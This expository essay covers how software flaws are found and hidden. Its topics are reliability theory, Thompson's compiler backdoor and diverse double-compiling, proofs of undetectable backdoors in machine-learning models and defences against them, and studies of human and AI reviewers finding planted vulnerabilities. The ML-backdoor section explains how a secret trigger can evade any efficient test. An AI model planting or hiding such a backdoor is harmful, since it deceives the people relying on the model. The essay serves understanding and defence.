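A large program has many flaws, some with much rarer triggers than others. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, worked out how such a program improves when people test it with random inputs and fix every flaw they find. If each test has probability *p* of triggering a flaw, the flaw survives *t* tests with probability about e^(−*pt*). Flaws with *p* far above 1/*t* have therefore almost certainly been found and fixed, while those with *p* far below 1/*t* rarely cause a failure. Most remaining failures come from flaws with *p* close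 to 1/*t*.

Suppose a program starts with 70 flaws. Ten of them are each triggered by one input in 100, another ten by one in 1,000, and so on down to ten that are each triggered by one in 100 million.

| Tests so far | Flaws left, on average | Chance that the next test fails |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63 | 1 in 21 |
| 1,000 | 53 | 1 in 210 |
| 10,000 | 43 | 1 in 2,100 |
| 100,000 | 33 | 1 in 21,000 |
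| 1,000,000 | 23 | 1 in 210,000 |

Every tenfold increase in testing makes the program ten times as reliable but removes only ten more flaws. In general, if the program starts with *N*₀ flaws and *k* is a constant that depends on the program and the range of the tests,

failure rate ≈ *k*/*t*

flaws left ≈ *N*₀ − *k* log *t*

Developers must test a program for at least about 10,000 hours to get it to run for 10,000 hours between failures. Engineers already knew this as a rule of thumb, and an earlier study of the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems had found that reliability improved just as slowly.

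The formula depends on the flaws being spread over a wide range of probabilities. If each of the 70 had responded to one input in 1,000, then 10,000 tests would almost certainly have removed them all. For any mixture of probabilities, a single flaw adds at most about 0.37/*t* to the failure rate after *t* tests, so *N*₀ flaws add at most about 0.37*N*₀/*t*. The IBM measurements suggest that the flaws in large commercial programs are spread widely, which is why Brady and colleagues expect most such programs to follow the slow curve.

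In the table's last row, the program fails about once in 210,000 uses but still has a third of its flaws. Reliability is therefore weak evidence that few flaws remain, which also weakens Raymond's argument that Linux would have collapsed if it had contained many deep bugs. Brady and colleagues add that a tester's failure rate is a very poor guide to how a program will behave when someone uses it differently. In their experience, a second tester often quickly found important bugs after the first had finished. Later rounds of fuzzing on Linux's USB drivers likewise found bugs that earlier rounds had missed.

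Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk described the consequences for fuzzing in *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery* (2020). Twice as many machines will find the same flaws in about half the time. But the number of machines needed grows exponentially with the number of additional flaws a tester wants to find in the same time. In the table, finding the next ten flaws always takes nine times the total number of tests already run.

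### Estimating what is left

The rule of 3/*n* uses only the fact that the tests found nothing. A method from ecology also uses what they did find. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, treats software testing as a search for new species, where a "species" might be a particular path through the program's code. The statisticians' tool for this problem is the Good-Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

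chance that the next input reveals a new species ≈ (species seen exactly once) / (inputs so far)

Any past input, had it come last, would have revealed a new path only if no other input had taken the same one. The share of inputs whose path no other input took therefore estimates the chance that the next input will take a new path. If a fuzzer has run a million inputs and 40 of them took paths that no other input took, that chance is about 1 in 25,000.

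This figure would also limit the chance that the next input triggers an undiscovered flaw if every flaw lay on its own path and crashed the program whenever an input took that path. But many flaws need a particular value as well as a particular path. Automated tests had run the faulty code in FFmpeg, a video program, millions of times without exposing its flaw. The estimate also assumes that future inputs will come from the same source as past ones, which isn't quite true even of a fuzzer that changes its inputs as it learns. And it measures how often new paths will appear, not how many remain, so a program with one unseen path could have the same estimate as a program with a million much rarer ones.

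### Whether publishing the code helps

In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson applies the result from *Murphy's law* to the debate about open source and argues that publishing a program's source code helps attackers and defenders equally. Suppose that hiding the code makes every flaw five times as hard to find. After 100,000 tests, the developers have removed only the flaws that 20,000 tests would have found with the code in view, so more flaws remain. But attackers without the code must also work five times as hard to find each one. These two effects cancel, so an attacker needs about the same effort to find the next flaw as if the code were public.

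This result requires a large number of independent flaws that people find at random and fix immediately. Anderson doesn't expect real systems to meet these conditions. He uses the theorem to see which departures from them matter, such as differences in how hard people look for flaws. The cryptographic processors that protect cash-machine PINs had existed for about 20 years with hardly any attention from outsiders. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, so the age of those flaws was no sign that they were hard to find. Anderson also notes that evaluators paid by a manufacturer are often much worse at finding flaws than people who want to break the product.

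His argument covers flaws that both attackers and defenders have to search for. An attacker who planted a backdoor already knows where it is, so making the code harder to examine hinders only the defenders. Open code should therefore have an advantage against planted flaws, as long as someone reads it.

### Why old flaws don't seem harder to find

The lifetimes that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured seem to conflict with this theory. They follow a roughly exponential curve, as if every flaw had the same chance of being found each year. If triggers differ as much as the theory requires, people should find the easy flaws first and the rest more and more slowly.

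Part of the answer may be that records of fixes leave out flaws nobody has found. In the theory, a flaw's chance of discovery at a given age is proportional to 1/age. In a 20-year-old project that introduces flaws at a steady rate, only flaws from the first ten years can have reached the age of ten, so the number of recorded fixes at a given age is proportional to (20 − age)/age. This gives relative counts of 3 at age five, 1 at age ten and ⅓ at age fifteen, a threefold drop every five years. An exponential curve with the measured average of 4.1 years drops by a factor of 3.4 every five years. The two curves would be hard to tell apart in real data.

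The theory and an exponential curve differ more for young flaws, where the theory predicts many more quick discoveries. Some of these discoveries may be missing from the data because flaws caught before release rarely enter the catalogue. The data are therefore compatible with the theory but don't confirm it.

The other possibility is that people often find flaws without hitting the trigger at all. Someone who is editing or reading a line of code may notice a mistake in it however rare the trigger is. Lohn (2018), in *Timelines for In-Code Discovery of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities and Supply-Chain Attacks*, measured how often programmers return to old code. He fitted the share of code changed after *n* new versions to the formula

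share changed = *A*(1 − e^(−*λn*))

where *A* is the share that programmers will eventually change and *λ* is the rate at which they get round to it. For the C++ code in Firefox, *A* was 78 percent for individual lines and 87 percent for whole files, but the rate was about eight times higher for files. After 20 versions, the formula gives 41 percent of lines changed, and nearly all of the files that would ever change. In glibc, a library that most Linux programs use, programmers changed only about 1 percent of the lines of C code per version.

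Lohn assumes that programmers notice a well-disguised flaw only when they change its line, and an obvious one when they change anything in the same file. This is crude, because people can also notice flaws while just reading code, and can miss them when changing code they don't understand. But under the formula, flaws in the 78 percent would have exponential lifetimes, and flaws in the other 22 percent would never appear in a study of fixes. An exponential curve for fixed flaws could therefore mislead, because it is compatible with a large stock of flaws that nobody will find by changing code.

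### A backdoor that is in nobody's source code

Even someone who reads every line of a program's source can miss a backdoor, because the computer doesn't run the source. It runs machine code, which a program called a compiler produces from the source. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed how to exploit this in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. The compiler for the programming language C was itself written in C, so its developers used each version to compile the next. An attacker could proceed like this:

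1. Change the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a second password that the attacker knows. Anyone who reads the compiler's source can still find this change.
2. Add another change, so that whenever the compiler compiles its own source, it inserts both changes.
3. Compile this source once and install the result as the official compiler.
4. Delete both changes from the source.

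The login program's source was clean all along, and the compiler's source is now clean too. But anyone who compiles it has to use the installed compiler, which puts both changes back. Thompson's attacker leaves nothing in any source file, whereas the xz attacker had to leave a line in the release archive, where Freund could find it. A specialist could still find the backdoor in the compiler's machine code, but that is slow work, and Thompson pointed out that an attacker could use the same trick at lower levels of the machine.

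David Wheeler developed a test for this attack and described it in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009). The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second compiler, written by somebody else. The resulting copy's machine code won't match the suspect's, because two compilers rarely translate a program in the same way, but the copy should do the same job. The tester then uses the copy to compile the suspect's source again. If the suspect is clean, the result should match it bit for bit, because both came from the same source through compilers that do the same job. If the suspect contains Thompson's trick, the two will differ, because the second compiler never inserted it.

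Wheeler demonstrated the method on GCC, a large and widely used compiler, and on a small one that another researcher, Wolfgang Goerigk, had corrupted on purpose. The second compiler used in the test can have faults, but it must not contain the same trick. An attacker would therefore have to corrupt every compiler that a tester might choose, which is much harder than corrupting one.

The comparison works only if compiling the same source the same way always gives the same result. Often it doesn't, because many build tools record the date or the machine's name in the finished program. Developers who want reproducible builds have to remove these differences first. Comparing independent builds would then expose an attacker who had corrupted one company's build machine, as happened at SolarWinds. It wouldn't expose Thompson's attack if everyone used the same corrupted compiler, so the two checks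 complement each other. Both establish only that the machine code matches the source, so neither would have caught Heartbleed, which was a mistake in the source.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

An AI model has no readable source to compare its weights with. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a customer could detect a backdoor in a model trained by someone else. In its example, a bank pays a dishonest company for a program that approves or refuses loans. The company wants to sell applicants a way to guarantee approval by slightly changing their applications. The researchers proved two main results, which differ in how much the bank is allowed to see.

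In the first case, the bank can only give the model inputs and look at its answers. The company adds a signature checker to the model. The checker treats one part of each application as a message and another part, such as the last few digits of several numbers, as a possible signature of that message. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the model's normal decision. Without the company's private key, no efficient procedure can find even one application that the original model and the altered one would treat differently. An efficient procedure here is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

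This method works on any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, and requires only that one-way functions exist. Nobody has proved that they do, but most of modern cryptography depends on their existence. The method does not disguise the signature checker, so someone who examined the model's weights might well notice it.

In the second result, the bank sees everything, including the weights and the training data. This proof covers only certain simple networks. One kind calculates a long list of features from each input. For each feature, it multiplies the input by a row of random numbers, adds up the results and takes a cosine. Training adjusts only how much each feature counts towards the answer.

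The company carries out the training honestly but cheats when it generates the random numbers. It chooses a secret list of numbers, *s*, and picks the rows so that multiplying any of them by *s* and adding up the results gives almost exactly a whole number plus a half. Adding *s* to an application then shifts every cosine by half a turn. Since

cos(2π(*z* + ½)) = −cos(2π*z*)

every feature changes sign, and so does the decision. To anyone who doesn't know *s*, the rows look like ordinary random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient test can tell the difference unless it can also solve certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers and base new encryption systems on them. A similar construction for another simple type of network relies on a different assumption, about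 the difficulty of finding a hidden group of connected points in a random network.

As with Thompson's attack, inspecting the source doesn't reveal the backdoor. The bank could verify that the company used the right data and training program and still receive a backdoored model. But this backdoor has a weakness that the signature checker doesn't. Anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get *s*, then use *s* on any application.

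Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the second kind of backdoor with ordinary Python software. In their best version, the secret key changed 99.9 percent of the model's decisions, while a random key changed about half, as expected by chance. They found no difference between the backdoored model and a clean one in six general-purpose statistical tests, but they did not try an attack designed for this backdoor. The networks had at most 128 inputs, and the researchers warn that nobody has established that the underlying mathematical problem is hard at that size. They therefore showed that the backdoor is easy to build, but not that the small version is undetectable.

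It is also unclear how much advantage this backdoor gives its owner. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in the cosine networks an outsider can efficiently find changes to the input that work even better than the secret one. Their construction avoids this problem and covers networks with many layers. Its owner can change any input greatly while hardly changing the model's output, and nobody else can do this efficiently. Even a tester with unlimited computing power could barely do better than guessing whether someone had planted the backdoor.

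Such a tester could find the secret by trying everything, but that wouldn't prove anybody had planted it, because honestly trained networks of this type contain similar secrets by chance. The proof requires a first layer of fixed random numbers that compresses the input, later layers that never stretch or shrink distances too much, and inputs made of whole numbers, so it doesn't cover ordinary language models. In 2024, Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues extended the 2022 work to some language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider the method far from practical. Even the "honest" models in it have to contain deliberately scrambled circuits.

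These theorems show that someone could plant an undetectable backdoor in certain kinds of model, if certain problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. They aren't evidence that such backdoors are common. They rule out a general-purpose scanner that certifies any model as free of backdoors, but testing and reading might still find the backdoors that people actually plant, which may be much cruder.

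### Defending without detecting

A customer who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. Further training won't reliably do this, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can rebuild any neural network so that the standard training method leaves it unchanged. They suggest that the customer supply the random numbers used in training, or add random noise to each input and average the model's answers. The noise works if it is larger than the change that triggers the backdoor. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design the backdoor to use a larger change, and too much noise makes the model's ordinary answers less accurate.

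Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, remove backdoors without looking for them, using an old method for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds most pairs of numbers correctly but gets some wrong. To add 20 and 7, a user can pick a random number, such as 5, have the program compute 20 + 5 and 7 − 5, and then have it add the two answers, 25 and 2. This avoids any error planted for 20 + 7, because the program is never given that pair. Repeating the process with other random numbers and taking the most common answer corrects most of the remaining errors.

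The method works because the correct answers obey a known rule that connects one question to others. It extends to several kinds of problem, including those where the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial formula. Nobody knows of a comparable rule for judging whether a letter is well written or a diagnosis is sound.

Another approach is to catch the trigger when somebody uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues study this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). An attacker chooses a function that gives yes-or-no answers, then receives a random input to serve as the trigger. The attacker makes a backdoored version that gives the wrong answer for the trigger and differs from the original on at most a small share *ε* of inputs. The defender receives either the original with a random input or the backdoored version with its trigger, and must say which.

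With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if and only if *ε* is much smaller than 1/*d*, where *d* is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the whole class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defender takes a small random sample of the function's own answers, learns a new function from them, and checks whether the two agree on the suspicious input. Repeating this with fresh samples and taking a vote makes the result more reliable. A very rare trigger, the worst case for someone testing at random, helps this defender because the samples will almost never include an altered answer.

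Real defenders have limited computing power. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that can be learned efficiently from examples. They also prove that none exists for general circuits of moderate size, assuming that one-way functions and a strong method for scrambling programs exist. An attacker can use the scrambling to hide the change. Both results depend on the trigger being random. If attackers could choose it, they could plant undetectable backdoors much more easily.

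Between these extremes, some classes allow a shortcut. A decision tree answers a series of yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches a result. When inputs are uniformly random, a backdoor that affects very few of them must require unusually many questions, so a defender can count the questions and reject any input that needs too many. This takes no longer than using the tree once. For shallow circuits, which can do more than small decision trees but less than general circuits, the paper leaves open whether an efficient defence exists.

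## Experiments on how many known flaws reviewers and tools find

Recall is the share of a program's flaws that a reviewer or tool finds. Nobody can calculate it for Linux or OpenSSL, because nobody knows how many flaws they still contain. Researchers can calculate it for a set of flaws they have planted or already listed, by counting how many of those flaws other people or tools find.

### Human reviewers

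In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review the security of a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None of the developers found all seven. More experienced developers didn't necessarily do better, and those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more that didn't exist. The reviewers may therefore have differed partly in how willing they were to report doubtful cases.

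*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 146 people, most of them software developers, reviewed a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays. The researchers did not mention security at first. Each person saw one of two vulnerabilities, both caused by a missing check on the input. In one version, the program pasted a user's input straight into a database command, which allows SQL injection. In the other, an employee could buy a negative number of days off, and the program would pay the employee instead of charging for them. Reviewers found the SQL injection much more easily, probably because textbooks describe that attack, whereas they had to think of the negative holidays themselves.

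The researchers then warned everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let them look again. Many who had missed it now found it, but 60 of the 146 (41 percent) still didn't. The researchers had also planted an ordinary bug to check that the people who missed the vulnerability were making an effort. Participants' results depended on how often they reviewed code in their normal work, so practice at reviewing may matter more than general experience.

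In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested whether asking reviewers to concentrate on security helps them find vulnerabilities. Their 150 participants reviewed a code change with two vulnerabilities, an error message that revealed sensitive information and an encryption method that is no longer safe. One group received no special instructions, a second was asked to concentrate on security, and two more were asked to do the same and given a security checklist. People asked to concentrate on security were eight times more likely to find the vulnerabilities. Adding a checklist did not significantly improve the results further, even when it was tailored to these two flaws.

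"Eight times" probably refers to odds, as is common in such analyses. Multiplying the odds by eight would raise a 20 percent chance of finding a flaw to 67 percent, for example, a large effect for such a short instruction.

Most real reviews seem to resemble the group that had no instructions. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 developers and surveyed 182 about security in code review, and most did not immediately mention security as a focus. Braz and colleagues also cite a finding that only about 1 percent of review comments in the Chromium browser project concerned possible security flaws. Reviewers could probably find more flaws if asked to look for them, though the 60 people who failed after a warning suggest that asking isn't enough.

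### Deliberately bad patches for Linux

People who know they are in an experiment may review code more carefully than they do at work. University of Minnesota researchers avoided this problem by testing Linux maintainers without telling them. Their "hypocrite commits" project submitted patches that looked helpful but were meant to introduce flaws. Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* reports five patches from two false accounts. A later review found that none of the deliberately faulty code had reached the main version of Linux, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*.

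This result is weak evidence that reviewers catch flaws, because maintainers can turn down or ignore a patch without noticing what is wrong with it. Even if all five patches had contained a flaw and reviewers had spotted every one, the sample would be tiny. If maintainers normally accepted 45 percent of such patches, they would still reject five in a row about one time in twenty. The patches also came from strangers, whereas Jia Tan had spent two years earning trust before adding the xz backdoor.

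In April 2021, the Linux Foundation asked the researchers to disclose all the bad patches and withdraw their paper. They apologised and withdrew it. The main objection was that the method used maintainers' time without their consent. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) called the project "inappropriately designed". Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* reports that the Foundation's advisory board had to re-review 435 contributions associated with the university.

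The board also recommended a guide to best practices, according to LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair*. But researchers who repeated the experiment with consent probably wouldn't get a realistic answer, because the maintainers would know that bad patches were coming.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a much larger test of automated tools. In the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, seven teams' systems had about 143 hours to find and fix flaws in real open-source programs without human help. The systems combined fuzzers with large language models. The organisers had planted 63 vulnerabilities, including one each in xz Utils and Log4j.

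DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the competing systems together found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent). The systems in the semifinal a year earlier found 37 percent and patched 25 percent. Each system did worse by itself. Buttercup, which placed second, found 28 vulnerabilities, according to NYU Tandon's *Alum-run cybersecurity company Trail of Bits wins big in DARPA’s Artificial Intelligence*.

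A system got credit for finding a flaw only if it submitted an input that made the program crash or misbehave in another way that the organisers' checks could detect. This largely rules out false alarms, but it also means that the 86 percent covers only flaws that such checks can detect.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the results in *SoK*. Some of them work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team. They ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same planted flaws, and it found 34 of the 63, including 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. They had aimed the fuzzer at the parts of each program through which the flaws could be reached, which made the flaws easier to find.

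The teams found 22 flaws that this fuzzer couldn't, and Zhang and colleagues credit the language models for most of them. Some of these flaws could be triggered only by an input in a complicated format, such as a PDF containing a particular kind of form. A fuzzer that alters files at random will almost never produce one, but a language model can read the code, work out the format and write a suitable file. The systems had help with 15 of the 22 flaws, which were in challenges that specified which recent change to examine. The changes with planted flaws were at most 1,407 lines long.

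Many of the misses had mundane causes. The systems in second and third place stopped working partway through the final. AddressSanitizer, the usual memory checker, could not detect one of the flaws, and only one team used the checker that could. Another flaw crashed the program only on the second run, so systems that tested each finding once discarded correct answers.

Seven flaws were missed by both the fuzzer and every team. Some required encryption steps that the language models kept getting wrong. Others were in a PDF program, where one easily triggered flaw caused so many hangs that the systems never reached the deeper flaws.

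The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, with 11 patches, while Zhang and colleagues counted 25, of which 12 were patched. In a follow-up programme that ended in March 2026, the teams found 83 vulnerabilities in real software, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Nobody can calculate recall from these figures, because the number of real flaws the systems missed is unknown.

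DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. That average counts every successful submission, including patches and assessments of bug reports, and several teams often succeeded on the same flaw. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives the total cost as $359,000, which works out to about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws, planted and real, that DARPA counted.

Fixes can also leave flaws behind. Zhang and colleagues asked Claude Code, a general-purpose AI programming tool, to repair the planted flaws. Of 53 patches, 20 passed every automatic test, but people who read them found that they were wrong. Some stopped the crash without correcting its cause.

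### Backdoors in compiled programs

The xz backdoor reached users as machine code. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems could find backdoors in machine code. They added backdoors to several open-source network programs and gave the systems the compiled programs, along with standard tools for analysing them. In most tasks, a system had to name the exact location of the backdoor. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 49 percent of the time, although the researchers had made little effort to hide the backdoors. On clean programs, the models reported nonexistent problems 28 percent of the time.

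One backdoor ran any command that arrived in a certain kind of network message. Claude Opus 4.6 found the right function and saw that it ran commands, but decided that this was probably a normal feature without checking where the commands came from. Fedora's developers came similarly close to finding the xz Utils backdoor when they worked around the Valgrind errors it caused.

*Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, a later table of results from Quesma, the company that built the test, shows that a version of GPT-5.2 Codex found 46 percent of the backdoors with no false alarms, while Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49 percent with a false-alarm rate of 17 percent. Newer models may do better. The test has only 33 tasks, so the absence of false alarms doesn't establish that the true rate is close to zero. Even 33 clean programs without a false alarm would be compatible with a true rate of about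 9 percent.

False alarms matter so much because most programs have no backdoor. Suppose one program in 1,000 has one, and a tool that performs like Gemini 3.1 Pro scans 100,000 programs. It would find 49 of the 100 backdoors and raise about 17,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 350 would be real. Grabowski and colleagues think a practical tool would need a false-alarm rate below 0.001 percent, which here would mean about one false alarm.

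Narrowing the search can make an alarm easier for a person to check. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) describes LILY, a tool that looks for backdoors in the changes between one release and the next. In a test with PHP, a programming language used for websites, the releases differed by more than 2.1 million lines, and LILY's reports pointed to 11 on average. Every report included code that revealed the backdoor. But comparing two releases can't expose a backdoor that is in both.

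### How planted flaws differ from natural ones

Recall depends heavily on which flaws the experimenters choose. The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge wrote most of theirs by hand, modelled on past vulnerabilities, so that language models couldn't rely on memorised answers. In some programs, they made most of the flaws easy for a fuzzer to find because they wanted to test patching there. With harder flaws in those programs, the 86 percent figure would probably have been lower.

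If Brady and colleagues' theory is right, years of testing have already removed most of the natural flaws with common triggers from an old program. Planted flaws haven't been through that testing, so they are probably easier to find on average than the natural flaws that remain. But they could be harder to find if the experimenter designs them to defeat a particular tool. Tests in which AI tools try to rediscover real flaws, such as one by the security company Forescout, partly avoid this problem, but they can use only flaws that somebody has already found.

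Participants in these tests also usually know, or soon suspect, that the code contains a flaw. A maintainer reading an ordinary patch has no such reason to keep looking, so reviewers are likely to find a larger share of flaws in these tests than in everyday work.

### Flaws that every reviewer misses

The number of flaws that two reviewers both miss depends on each reviewer's recall and on how much their misses overlap. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each reviewer finds 80 percent of them. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer finds 80 percent of the 20 flaws the first one missed, which leaves 4. If they miss exactly the same flaws, 20 remain.

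Reviewers can miss the same flaws even when they never talk to each other, because some flaws are harder for everyone to find. Suppose that 80 of the 100 flaws are easy and each reviewer finds 95 percent of them, while the other 20 are hard and each reviewer finds 20 percent of those. Each reviewer still finds 80 percent overall.

| Reviewers | Flaws left if misses are independent | Flaws left with 20 hard flaws | Flaws left if misses coincide |
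|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 13 | 20 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 6.6 | 20 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 2.1 | 20 |

The seven systems in the AI Cyber Challenge together missed nine of the 63 planted flaws. If each had found 28, as Buttercup did, and their misses had been independent, they would together have missed only about one. The comparison is rough because the other systems' scores for finding flaws were some higher and some lower than Buttercup's, but the gap is large. It isn't surprising, since nearly all of the systems used similar fuzzers and all had access to language models from the same few companies.

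Searching in a different way may help more than adding another similar reviewer. PentesterLab (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic had 45 AI agents look for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. Agents that coordinated their work found many flaws that independently assigned agents missed, and the two sets of findings overlapped surprisingly little.

A small overlap between searches also suggests that many flaws remain. If two independent searches each find 20 flaws and only 4 are the same, each has found a fifth of the other's flaws, and so probably about a fifth of all the flaws. That implies roughly 100 flaws in total, of which about 64 are still hidden. If the two searches tend to miss the same flaws, the true number is higher.

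## What AI tools found when they reread old code

In 2026, several companies had AI models read the source code of operating systems, web servers and other software that people had been checking for decades. This was close to a natural experiment on how much earlier readers had missed. But the companies also spent far more on reading the code than most of these projects could ever afford, so the new discoveries might be due to the models' ability or just the extra effort.

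Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published the most detail. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes searches with a model that the company had decided not to release publicly. The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated container and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. Separate copies of the model then took one file each, starting with the highest-rated. Each copy read the code, guessed at a flaw and ran the program to test the guess. A final copy read their reports and discarded the trivial ones.

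### A crash that needed an impossible number

The oldest flaw they describe was in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD. TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, numbers the bytes that one computer sends to another, and the receiver confirms which have arrived. In 1998, OpenBSD added an extension called SACK, which lets the receiver confirm separate ranges so that the sender can resend only what is missing. The sender keeps a list of the gaps, or "holes". When a new confirmation arrives, the vulnerable code works like this:

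1. It checks that the end of the confirmed range is plausible, but doesn't check the start. This is normally harmless.
2. It goes through the list and shrinks or deletes any hole that the range covers.
3. If the range starts after the highest byte confirmed so far, there must be a new hole in between, so the code adds one to the end of the list.
4. If step 2 has just deleted the only hole, step 3 has nothing to attach the new one to. The code writes to an empty memory address, and the machine crashes.

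A single range seems unable to cause both steps. It would have to start at or before the hole's first byte to delete the whole hole, and also start after the highest confirmed byte, which comes later, to add a new one.

But TCP's numbers return to zero after about 4.3 billion, so OpenBSD compared them like hours on a clock, where one number is later than another if it is less than half a turn ahead. Suppose the hole starts at 12 o'clock, the highest confirmed byte is at 2, and an attacker sends a range that starts at 7. Seven is five hours after 2, so it counts as later than the highest confirmed byte. It is also five hours before 12, so it counts as earlier than the hole. Genuine numbers are never that far apart, but the code accepted the attacker's because the check in step 1 was missing.

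Anthropic ran its search on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for less than $20,000 in total, which also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

Niels Provos, who had added the faulty code to OpenBSD in November 1998, tested whether finding the flaw required an unreleased model. He describes the tests in APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026). He gave the old code to Claude Sonnet 4.6, an ordinary commercial model, using software he had written to coordinate AI agents. The model identified the flaw by reading the code but didn't demonstrate it. With some steering, Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote a fuzzer for that one function. The fuzzer tried the possible inputs in seconds, and only two of 4.3 billion sequence numbers triggered the crash.

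Someone trying numbers at random would have had about one chance in two billion of success per attempt, even with everything else set up correctly. Trying every number was easy for someone who already suspected the function. Provos knew which code to choose, so his test doesn't show that an ordinary model would have picked this flaw out of a whole operating system. His later searches are better evidence. He reports using GLM 5.1, a model whose developer publishes the weights, to find an eighteen-year-old flaw in a widely used library. He doesn't name the library because its developers were still working on a fix. Searching one codebase with the commercial models cost him $30 to $150.

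The ability to do this kind of work had spread quickly among AI models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* reports that the security company Forescout tested 50 models in 2026 and none failed at basic vulnerability research. A year earlier, 55 percent of the models it tested had failed.

### Five million tests of the same line

FFmpeg decodes video for most browsers and streaming services. In the H.264 video format, each frame consists of one or more slices, and FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each small block of the picture belongs to. Each entry can hold a number up to 65,535, which FFmpeg also used to mean "no slice". This was safe for ordinary videos, which have only a few slices per frame. But if an attacker made a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from zero, the last would be number 65,535. FFmpeg would then treat positions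 outside the picture as part of that slice and write beyond the memory it had set aside.

The "no slice" value dates from 2003, but it became dangerous only in 2010, when programmers reorganised the code. Automated tools had since run the faulty line five million times, according to a figure from Anthropic that PiunikaWeb (2026) repeats. Presumably none of those tests used a frame with anywhere near 65,536 slices, so repeating them did little to expose the flaw. Carlini and colleagues don't consider the flaw critical, because an attacker would struggle to do more with it than crash the program.

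The model also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, that was far simpler and far more dangerous. Part of its file-sharing server copied up to 400 bytes from the network into a space with room for 96, which let a stranger on the internet take full control of the machine. Programmers have known about this type of mistake for decades. Carlini and colleagues conclude that a model can search nearly every important file, including those people skip because "obviously someone would have checked that before."

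A careful reader could easily have missed the OpenBSD flaw, because finding it required noticing how three harmless-looking pieces of code interact. The FreeBSD flaw was a copy four times too large for its space, which is much easier to spot, so probably few careful readers examined that function in 17 years. As with OpenSSL's heartbeat code, people had reviewed the whole system in public for years but had apparently looked very little at this part.

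Anthropic also tests its models on about 1,000 projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's continuous fuzzing service. Mythos Preview made one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points into these programs and produced 595 crashes of the two mildest grades. It also took complete control of ten fully patched programs, so years of fuzzing had missed serious flaws in at least those ten.

### How many of the findings are real

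Anthropic keeps a public tally of its findings in open-source software.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

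The later figures come from Anthropic's dashboard (2026). By May, the company had searched more than 1,000 projects, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), and had reported vulnerabilities to 281. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives 281 as the number searched. However, the dashboard at the time listed "1,596 vulnerabilities across 281 open source projects" that Anthropic had disclosed, according to a copy a programmer posted to a security mailing list (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*).

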